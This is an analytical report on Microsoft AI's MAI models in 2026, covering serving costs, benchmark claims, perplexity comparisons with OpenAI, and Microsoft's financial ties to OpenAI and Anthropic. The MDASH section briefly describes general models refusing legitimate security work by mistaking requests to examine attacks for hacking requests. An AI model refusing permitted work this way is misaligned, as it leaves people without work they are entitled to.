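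The resulting model can run on Nvidia's H100 and the even older A100, as well as on the newest chips, which Microsoft AI attributes to its small size. At one byte for each of its 137 billion parameters, MAI-Code-1-Flash takes up about 137 gigabytes. The H100 and the larger version of the A100 each have 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can just hold the model and four leave plenty of room for users' conversations. At the same precision, MAI-Thinking-1 needs about 962 gigabytes, more than the 640 in a standard server with eight of these chips.

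Older chips are also slower, but the model has only 5 billion active parameters. It needs about 10 billion operations per token, compared with about 69 billion for MAI-Thinking-1, so it can still answer quickly on a slower chip.

Using older chips also frees newer ones for other work, and Amy Hood told investors on 29 July that demand for computing still exceeded supply. However, Microsoft hasn't published figures for the saving in Excel, so the tenfold gain it projected in June remains unconfirmed.

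### Is the Excel model as good as GPT-5.6?

Microsoft AI bases its claim of parity on "user feedback from production traffic". This has one advantage over a benchmark, because the people giving feedback are doing their own work with their own spreadsheets. GPT-5.6 is also harder to match than GPT-5.4, the model Suleyman used as the comparison in his Excel projection at Build.

But users notice some errors more easily than others. Suppose someone asks for last quarter's total sales and the model writes a formula that leaves out the final row. The total looks plausible, so the user is satisfied and the feedback counts as positive. To catch such mistakes, Microsoft would have to check the answers directly.

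The routing could also distort the comparison. If Copilot sends simple requests to the MAI model and difficult ones to GPT-5.6, equal satisfaction would suggest that the MAI model is weaker, because its requests were easier. A fair test would assign requests to the two models at random. Microsoft AI doesn't report whether it did this, what it counted as feedback, or which tasks are "the most common".

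The claim doesn't cover uncommon tasks, which may matter most to a company. A finance department can probably sort a column without help but may want an agent to find out why two budgets disagree. Parity on common tasks is plausible for a small model trained specifically for Excel, and it would justify sending those tasks to the cheaper model, but not removing GPT-5.6 from Excel.

### What developers did with the coding model

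At Build, Microsoft was offering MAI-Code-1-Flash to about 10 per cent of individual GitHub Copilot users. By late July, "millions of developers" had used it, according to Microsoft AI. GitHub Copilot had 50 million users in all.

Developers were 6 per cent more likely to return on several days with Microsoft's model than with GPT-5.4 Mini, and 11 per cent more likely than with Claude Haiku 4.5. Microsoft AI doesn't publish the underlying rates, but these figures and the 10 per cent rise in acceptance are probably relative changes. If developers accept 30 per cent of another model's code, a relative gain of 10 per cent would bring the rate to 33 per cent.

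Both competitors are small, cheap models, so the results support using MAI-Code-1-Flash for the work such models normally do. They provide little evidence that it could replace Claude Opus or GPT-5.6 on a difficult programming job, and Nadella told investors that developers could still use OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models.

The groups of users may also have differed. VS Code can pick the MAI model for people who leave the choice on automatic, while people who select Haiku themselves may have different kinds of projects. Without random assignment, Microsoft can't tell how much of the difference in return rates comes from the model.

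The token figure is harder to interpret. Computing costs depend on total use, which a few very long agent sessions can dominate, and the median does not reflect how long those sessions are. Microsoft AI also found that developers started more turns with its model, perhaps because they enjoyed working with it or because they had to ask again. If each turn used 10 per cent fewer tokens but developers started 15 per cent more turns, total token use would rise by 3.5 per cent.

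### Cheaper images and voices

The saving in PowerPoint is the clearest of the July results. Suleyman names the comparison model, GPT-Image-2, and gives the saving in Microsoft's own computing costs, which he did not do in his June projection for Excel. An 84 per cent cut means the same chips can make about six times as many images.

"Up to" means this is the best case, and Microsoft gives no average. Nadella credited the saving to MAI-Image-2.5, while Suleyman credited the smaller Flash version. In April, Microsoft had told investors that an earlier model, MAI-Image-2, raised GPU efficiency by up to 260 per cent. That is 3.6 times as many images per chip, or a 72 per cent cut in cost. If the lab used the same baseline both times, it may have improved considerably in three months.

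The voice result is harder to assess because Microsoft doesn't name the model that MAI-Voice-2-Flash replaced in Dynamics 365 Contact Center, which companies such as T-Mobile and EasyJet use to build call-centre agents. Microsoft had its own speech technology long before MAI, so the old model may not have been OpenAI's. If it wasn't, the 89 per cent saving helps Microsoft's margins but doesn't reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Suleyman wrote "up to 89%", but Nadella left out "up to" when he repeated the figure to investors the same day.

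MAI-Transcribe-1.5 went into Dragon Copilot, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. Dragon Copilot has 170,000 users and handled 28 million patient encounters in the quarter to June, but Suleyman says only that the model is used in its multilingual workflow. In Microsoft's own tests, the model halved the error rate. That is valuable in medicine, where one wrong word can change a dose, but it could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 5 or from 2 per cent to 1.

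The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* warned that as Microsoft cuts its costs, Copilot customers could end up paying the same price for weaker AI. PowerPoint is a possible example, since MAI-Image-2.5 ranked clearly behind OpenAI's Image-2 at Build. Microsoft also has a reason to choose a cheaper model whenever users won't notice, because they pay a fixed subscription.

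The available evidence doesn't show that quality fell. In OneDrive, users saved their results more often after MAI-Image-2.5-Flash became the default for the main editing features. Microsoft (2026) also reported that satisfaction with Copilot had doubled over three quarters. But that figure covers the whole product, and Microsoft was also adding Claude and better OpenAI models during that period, so not much of the increase can be attributed to MAI.

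### MDASH replaces most of the work

Microsoft's security business gives the most detailed example of partial replacement. MDASH, a system for finding and repairing security flaws in software, has more than 100 agents that look for possible flaws, check whether they are real and fix them. On 27 July Microsoft added its first security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to MDASH. The lab built it from MAI-Code-1-Flash, according to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026). Models derived from the same small coding model were now used in both Excel and security.

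Microsoft's figures for the new model's share of the work differ. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gives a target of up to 90 per cent of tasks, with GPT-5.4 handling the rest. David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, put the share at roughly 95 per cent, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). The Microsoft AI model card refers to replacing 80 per cent of MDASH's existing models. These figures may count different things, since one agent's model can handle many tasks, but Microsoft has not explained how they relate.

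The change halved MDASH's costs compared with Microsoft's previous best version of the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. Two days later, Nadella told investors that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in its harness did better than Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, "at half the cost". The announcement gives no cost for Mythos, so he seems to have mistaken the saving over the OpenAI version for a saving over Mythos.

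GPT-5.4 may do a tenth of MDASH's tasks but still use most of the computing, even though the new system costs half as much as the old one. Suppose the old system spent $100, the hard tasks cost the same as before, and the MAI model does the easier ones for a tenth of their old cost. The easier tasks must have accounted for about $56, because cutting that by nine tenths saves $50. GPT-5.4 then accounts for $44 of the new $50. Even if the MAI model does the easier tasks for a third of their old cost, GPT-5.4 accounts for half the bill.

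With both models, MDASH solved 96 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test with more than 1,500 tasks from 188 software projects. The four competitors in Microsoft's chart scored between 83 and 86 per cent. But Microsoft's entry is a system with two models and over 100 specialised agents, while the others appear as single models. Its lead is therefore good evidence for MDASH as a whole, but weak evidence that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash itself is better than Mythos. According to the technology site gmagazine, the tasks involve reproducing known flaws, which is easier than finding unreported ones.

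The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* emphasised that Microsoft still depended on OpenAI for the toughest tasks. That is true, though Microsoft's licence covers GPT-5.4. A security company also has a particular reason to keep several models, because a general model may mistake a request to examine an attack for a request for help with hacking, and refuse it. Nadella told investors that a company "can't be subject to the refusals of one model".

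### The August releases

MAI-Thinking-1 became widely available on 12 August, when Microsoft opened a public preview in Foundry. Developers could then compare the flagship with other models on their own work. Its use in Foundry depends on customers choosing it, whereas Microsoft decides which models run in Excel or PowerPoint.

The coding model's update had a more immediate effect. Microsoft AI released MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on 11 August, according to the timeline in *Microsoft AI の変遷* (Kanemitsu, 2026), a Japanese slide presentation on the lab. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) describes the update as a response to developers' requests for better performance in command-line work and in .NET, Microsoft's software framework. The model improved by 22 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and by 15 per cent on .NET tasks.

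The gains in everyday use were smaller. "Code survival" rose by 4 per cent and return visits by 9 per cent. Microsoft AI doesn't define code survival, but the term usually means the share of a model's code that is still in the project some time later. It is a better measure than acceptance, because a developer may accept a suggestion and then delete it.

Microsoft also cut the price to a quarter of version 1.0's, and the new model uses 25 per cent fewer tokens to complete a task. If the cut applies to the price per token, a job that used to cost a dollar now costs about 19 cents. The model also generates tokens 25 per cent faster, so with fewer tokens to write, it finishes an answer in about 40 per cent less time. Microsoft AI attributes the lower price to more efficient training and serving, and says it is passing the savings on to customers.

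On 7 October, Microsoft AI released a version of the model that developers can download and run on their own computers. This version is smaller because it stores each parameter in 3 bits. If version 1.1 has the same 137 billion parameters as its predecessor, they take up about 51 gigabytes. Microsoft AI recommends a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory, which few developers have. Developers who run the model themselves pay Microsoft nothing for its answers, and Microsoft doesn't have to use its own chips to produce them.

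## A larger base model and the ties that remain, October to December 2026

While Microsoft was putting small models into Excel and GitHub Copilot, its lab was training a much larger one. Microsoft AI (2026) announced on 15 October that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1, has about a third as many parameters in total and fewer than half as many active.

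The lab used 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026). That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, three and a half times as many as MAI-Base-1 took. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the run would have cost about $58 million. Microsoft spent almost $116 billion on capital projects in the year to June 2026, so it could afford many such runs.

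If the chips did useful work at the same average rate as before, pre-training took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. By the 6*ND* rule, that is enough for about 45 trillion tokens. Both figures are rough because the lab may have improved its software or used a different number format.

Microsoft said MAI-Base-2 was "currently undergoing post-training" and gave no release date, price or public benchmark results. It said it planned to license the weights to "trusted partners" through Foundry, which is much narrower than publishing them for anyone to download.

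### What Suleyman told his staff

At a staff meeting on the day of the announcement, Suleyman said that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He also said that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power OpenAI had used. Business Insider reported his remarks, which 凤凰网 retold in Chinese in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Microsoft had privately compared its model with several of OpenAI's, including one code-named Spud, which powers GPT-5.6.

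If Microsoft used exactly a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, OpenAI used about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is possible, but OpenAI has not published a figure to check it against. OpenAI also trained its model earlier, since GPT-5.6 was already in Excel in July, before Microsoft's run began. Training methods improve quickly, so a lab that starts later should need less computation to reach the same quality. The saving is still impressive if true, but part of it probably comes from Microsoft's later start.

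Suleyman's other claim, that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model, can't be literally true of total training computation. He did not name the DeepSeek model, but Microsoft's announcement compares MAI-Base-2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which has about 49 billion active parameters. To use twelve times as many operations as MAI-Base-2, DeepSeek would have had to train that model on roughly 900 trillion tokens, about 30 times as much text as Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Base-1.

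The announcement's wording makes more sense. It describes MAI-Base-2 as "4-12x more pre-training FLOPs-efficient", where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. This looks like the efficiency gain that the lab uses to compare its own designs, which depends on both the quality reached and the computation used. By that measure, Microsoft can be twelve times as efficient even if its run was larger than DeepSeek's. The twelvefold figure Suleyman gave his staff is the top of the announced range.

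### How to measure prediction error

Suleyman's comparison with OpenAI rests on how well each base model predicts text. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss that Microsoft AI used on its scaling ladder. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. A tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

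L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th one. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, so L, their average, is 0.768. A lower L is better. Raising *e* to the power −L converts it to a typical probability per token, here about 46 per cent.

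On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the perplexity scores of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Faisal's *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (2026) reports that Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test. The table lists them with some of OpenAI's scores. The GPT-4.5 score comes from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, and the last column is derived from the scores.

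| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| An OpenAI model that has produced new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

MAI-Base-1 was therefore about level with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in early 2025. MAI-Base-2 is clearly better, but it trails the model with the lowest score in the table by about as much as it leads MAI-Base-1. OpenAI's newest models all score below 0.8.

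### Better, or in the same ballpark?

Suleyman's public claim in November was weaker than what he had told his staff in October. He wrote that the score of 0.819 put MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If Microsoft's model had clearly beaten OpenAI's on this test, he would presumably have said so.

Both statements could be true, because a model's score depends on the text used to test it. Microsoft's private comparison may have used texts that had also guided the lab's development, as with MAI-Base-1, and this would favour its model. OpenAI's test is therefore better evidence, and it suggests that Microsoft's model is roughly equal to GPT-5.6's base model.

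The choice of test text could also favour Microsoft. OpenAI tests on computer code that it kept out of its own training data. Code made up more than half of the pre-training text for MAI-Base-1, and if Microsoft used a similar mixture again, MAI-Base-2 should do especially well on code. Microsoft also collects its own data, so unless it checked for overlap, its training data may include some of the test code.

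*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some reassurance about the use of code. Ivanov tested the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three collections correlated strongly, so among these models, one that predicts code well usually predicts other text well too.

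OpenAI's test set is also small, as the company admits. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement, according to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The post describes this as unlikely but possible.

### Why the tokenizer matters

Two labs can't compare log-perplexity directly if their models divide text differently, because it is averaged per token. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and a model scores 0.8 on it, while another splits the same file into 200 tokens and a second model scores 1.0. The total error is 250 × 0.8 = 200 for the first model and 200 × 1.0 = 200 for the second, so they predicted the file equally well even though the first has the better score.

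Dividing the total by the file's length removes the problem. Both models in the example score about 0.29 bits per byte, after conversion from natural logarithms to base 2. Suleyman suggested that labs may need to use this measure for future comparisons.

Microsoft did not need the conversion this time because MAI-Base-2, like MAI-Base-1, uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so its scores are directly comparable with OpenAI's.

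Anthropic's models are harder to place on OpenAI's scale. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measured its models with its own code, so according to oaoage only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has no point on OpenAI's scale.

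### How Microsoft could test OpenAI's model

Few outsiders could have made Suleyman's comparison, because it requires the probability the model assigns to every token in a text. A company that rents a model usually receives only the text the model writes. The company also rents the finished model, after reinforcement learning has changed those probabilities, rather than the base model.

Microsoft has much better access, because its licence covers OpenAI's weights and, for some years, its research methods. It could load an OpenAI base model onto its own chips, run the same text through both models and compare the results. Suleyman may also have known how much computing power OpenAI had used because of the research rights. According to 凤凰网, he told staff that the comparison was confidential and drew on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models.

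This access lets Microsoft see how far behind OpenAI it is without waiting for a product or a published benchmark, which other labs can't do. But outsiders can't check a confidential comparison. Suleyman published the November score with OpenAI's permission, which makes that result more credible than the October claim. That permission doesn't mean OpenAI agrees with everything Suleyman said about its model.

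His reply also had a safety purpose. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. Faisal calls Microsoft the idea's "first volunteer", but in the words he quotes, Microsoft commits only to sharing its scores. Suleyman did not name a score at which Microsoft would stop, but he has now backed a metric that could provide the measurable limit missing from his 2025 essay.

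### What the base model's score leaves out

Log-perplexity measures a model before it is trained to reason or use tools. OpenAI's models show how much that later training can add. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same base score, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on AECI, a capabilities index Kaplan uses in his article.

GPT-4.5 is an even better example. Its base score of 0.876 is clearly better than o3's, but its AECI score of 137 is 12 points lower. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length, while GPT-4.5 was a larger model without that training. If Microsoft had compared only the base models, it would have picked the weaker product.

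Don't Worry About the Vase draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's curve, which changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, OpenAI improved its products mainly through later training.

Ivanov estimated how large this effect is for open-weight models. He fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At the same log-perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than better prediction. The 95 per cent range for that share is 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov warns the result may not apply to closed models such as Microsoft's and OpenAI's.

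Kaplan calls prediction error "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A better base model gives Microsoft a stronger starting point for reinforcement learning. But the forecast is imprecise. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of prediction error.

MAI-Thinking-1 lost to Kimi K2.6 despite having a strong base model, which is a reason for caution about Microsoft's later training. OpenAI also has years more experience turning base models into reasoning models. MAI-Base-2 is good evidence that Microsoft can now pre-train a model close to those behind OpenAI's recent products, which it could not do in 2025, but weak evidence that a finished MAI model will match those products.

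### The models launched at Ignite

On 17 November, at Ignite, its conference for business customers, Microsoft launched seven more MAI models. It emphasised price even more than it had at Build. Microsoft AI compares three of them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Work | Result and price, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Demanding programming by agents | 98 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 per cent of the price; 96 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5 per cent of the price |
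| MAI Code 2 Flash | Frequent, everyday programming | Matches GPT-6 Luna at 65 per cent of the price, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20 per cent |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Computer security | Beats GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E test at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task |

The launch also included MAI Image 2.7, an image generator, and MAI Realtime 1, a speech-to-speech model for spoken conversation. A voice assistant usually needs one model to transcribe speech, another to work out an answer and a third to read it aloud. MAI already had models for the first and last steps, but a developer might well use OpenAI's for the second. MAI Realtime 1 can do all three, so it competes with OpenAI for the second step.

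Both coding models became generally available on GitHub that day, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026). Their predecessor had a much narrower release at Build.

### Almost as good for much less

MAI Code 2 is said to offer 96 per cent of the quality of Opus 5.5 for 5 per cent of the price, but how many more failures that means depends on how often Opus succeeds. If Opus solves 75 of 100 tasks, MAI Code 2 solves 72, and failures rise from 25 to 28, an increase of 12 per cent. If Opus solves 95, MAI Code 2 solves about 91, and failures rise from 5 to almost 9, an increase of about 75 per cent. A company that pays programmers to fix failed work needs to know which case applies.

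The result may also depend heavily on the test. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, warns of a "SWE-Atlas cliff", which suggests the model does much worse on SWE-Atlas, another coding benchmark.

By Microsoft's figures, MAI Code 2 costs 40 per cent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 per cent as much as Opus 5.5, so Opus costs eight times as much as Sol. If Microsoft used the same test for both comparisons, Sol reaches about 98 per cent of Opus's quality. A customer who now pays $100 for work by Opus could therefore get nearly the same quality from OpenAI for about $12.50, or from Microsoft for $5. Leaving Anthropic for OpenAI would save about $87.50, and choosing Microsoft instead would save about $7.50 more.

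These public prices don't show whether MAI Code 2 costs Microsoft less to run in its own products than GPT-6.1 Sol, which Microsoft can use there without paying a fee.

The security result could matter more for Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. If MAI Cyber 2 Flash really works better than GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the GPT-5.4 that MDASH used in July, Microsoft may no longer need OpenAI for MDASH's hardest tasks. But if Microsoft again compared a whole system of agents with single models, as it did in July, the result reflects the system's strength more than the new model's, though a cost of less than 2 per cent would be remarkable either way.

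None of these comparisons includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the chart OpenAI published five days after the launch. Log-perplexity is therefore the closest thing to a shared test, and MAI-Base-2 trails OpenAI's newest models on it. That test doesn't measure MAI Code 2 as a product, and OpenAI is not a neutral tester of its own models. Microsoft has made a reasonable case that its coding models are cheap for their quality, but not that they are as good as the strongest models on sale.

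### A decision model built on Google's Gemma

On the day of the Ignite launch, Microsoft also made Decision-1.1 generally available. It picks from a limited set of answers, for example to decide which department should handle a complaint or whether an agent should go on to the next step. A reasoning model can do this too, but it writes out a long chain of thought first, which is slow and expensive when there are only a few options.

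Decision-1.1 also outputs a confidence level with each answer. If these levels are well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right. An application can accept high-confidence answers and pass less certain cases to a person or a stronger model. Copilot's router similarly picks a model for each request, although no source reports that it uses Decision-1.1.

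Dotson reports that Microsoft built Decision-1.1 on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, rather than training it from scratch. He describes the model separately from the MAI family. Microsoft's claims about independent training therefore don't cover everything it sells under its own name.

Gemma was a sensible choice because the job is narrow and a small model is enough. It would be a poorer base for Microsoft's most capable models, since Google has little reason to give a competitor anything close to its best models.

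Microsoft is also making it easier for customers to adapt models themselves. Foundry now lets them train supported models with reinforcement learning, using their own data on computers Microsoft runs. A preview feature lets a company's experts rate and comment on the steps an agent took. This helps with the main difficulty of Frontier Tuning, because expert ratings can provide a score where software can't tell a good answer from a bad one. But experts' time is expensive, so most companies will probably rate only a small sample.

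### Where Microsoft still uses outside models

By the end of November, MAI had models for code, security, images and speech, but no new general reasoning model. Microsoft AI's site still listed MAI-Thinking-1 for general reasoning at the time of Ignite, and the lab had not announced a finished model based on MAI-Base-2. Microsoft therefore still needed OpenAI and Anthropic for much of what Copilot does. The table gives the latest public evidence for each kind of work.

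| Work | Main models | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat in Microsoft 365 Copilot | OpenAI | March 2026 |
| Long tasks in Copilot Cowork | Anthropic | March 2026 |
| Agent mode in Office | OpenAI and Anthropic, with a growing share for OpenAI | 2026, after the first months |
| Common tasks in Excel | MAI for at least some requests | July 2026 |
| Difficult programming in GitHub Copilot | OpenAI and Anthropic, with MAI Code 2 as an option since Ignite | July and November 2026 |
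| The hardest tasks in MDASH | OpenAI | July 2026 |

Some of this evidence is old for a fast-moving field, and Copilot's router can change its mix of models without an announcement, so MAI's share may have grown since. But MAI-Base-2 can't have taken over ordinary chat, because Microsoft had not finished training it.

### OpenAI as an investment

Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models it is trying to replace. Ehsan values the stake at $135 billion, but that figure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion. Investors have since valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

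Microsoft's stake has not grown by the same proportion, because OpenAI sold new shares to other investors. In February 2026, the existing shares were worth $730 billion, and most of the rise to $852 billion was new money. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares and its stake was 27 per cent before the sale, it would now own about 23 per cent, worth roughly $197 billion. That is about 5 per cent of Microsoft's market value of $4 trillion in October. The stake is worth that much only on paper, because Microsoft can't easily sell so large a share of a private company.

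The stake gives Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to succeed even as MAI competes with it. 凤凰网 notes that Suleyman may reduce the value of Microsoft's investment when he criticises OpenAI's models. A customer who leaves OpenAI for an MAI model brings Microsoft revenue but hurts a company it partly owns. The stake also protects Microsoft if MAI fails, since OpenAI would probably be worth more with one fewer competitor.

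### OpenAI as a customer

OpenAI's purchases of computing tie it to Microsoft more than its models do, at least in money. Microsoft's backlog of commercial contracts grew by 99 per cent in the year to the end of March 2026, from about $315 billion to $627 billion. Without OpenAI, it grew by only 26 per cent.

Those figures imply a minimum for OpenAI's share. Even if none of the $315 billion had come from OpenAI, growth of 26 per cent would have brought the rest of the backlog to $397 billion. OpenAI must therefore have accounted for at least $230 billion, or 37 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because OpenAI was already an Azure customer a year earlier. Hood had told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI's share was about 45 per cent.

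The backlog covers all of Microsoft's commercial contracts, including those for Office and Windows, so OpenAI's share of Azure's part alone must be higher. Relying on OpenAI for this much is also a risk, because OpenAI has to earn or raise the $230 billion before it can pay, and that sum is not far below Microsoft's total revenue in the year to June 2025. MAI's models can't replace that income. If OpenAI cut its purchases, Microsoft would have to find other customers for data centres it is building with OpenAI in mind.

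### Anthropic as supplier and customer

Microsoft has a similar relationship with Anthropic on a smaller scale. In November 2025, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft would therefore receive at least six times its investment in sales, though its profit would be smaller because it has to supply the computing.

Microsoft also pays Anthropic, reportedly $2 billion or more a year, for Claude in Copilot. MAI Code 2 seems designed to reduce that spending, since it is much cheaper than Opus. But Microsoft could stop using Claude in Copilot and still earn money from Anthropic as a cloud customer.

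### How far OpenAI has moved from Azure

OpenAI has been reducing its own dependence on Microsoft. Its contracts with Amazon come to $138 billion, and it agreed in 2025 to buy a reported $300 billion of computing from Oracle. Together, these are well above the $250 billion it promised Microsoft in October 2025. OpenAI can now also sell its models through any cloud.

OpenAI still relies on Azure for more than chips. ChatGPT's memory, which keeps details about users from one conversation to the next, uses Microsoft's Cosmos DB database, according to The Stack. OpenAI also trains its models using Azure Kubernetes Service, which manages software across many machines. The Stack expects OpenAI to struggle to replace these services. OpenAI would have to move the stored memories of ChatGPT's users to a new database without losing any or interrupting the service, whereas Microsoft can switch the model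 behind a Copilot feature from one request to the next.
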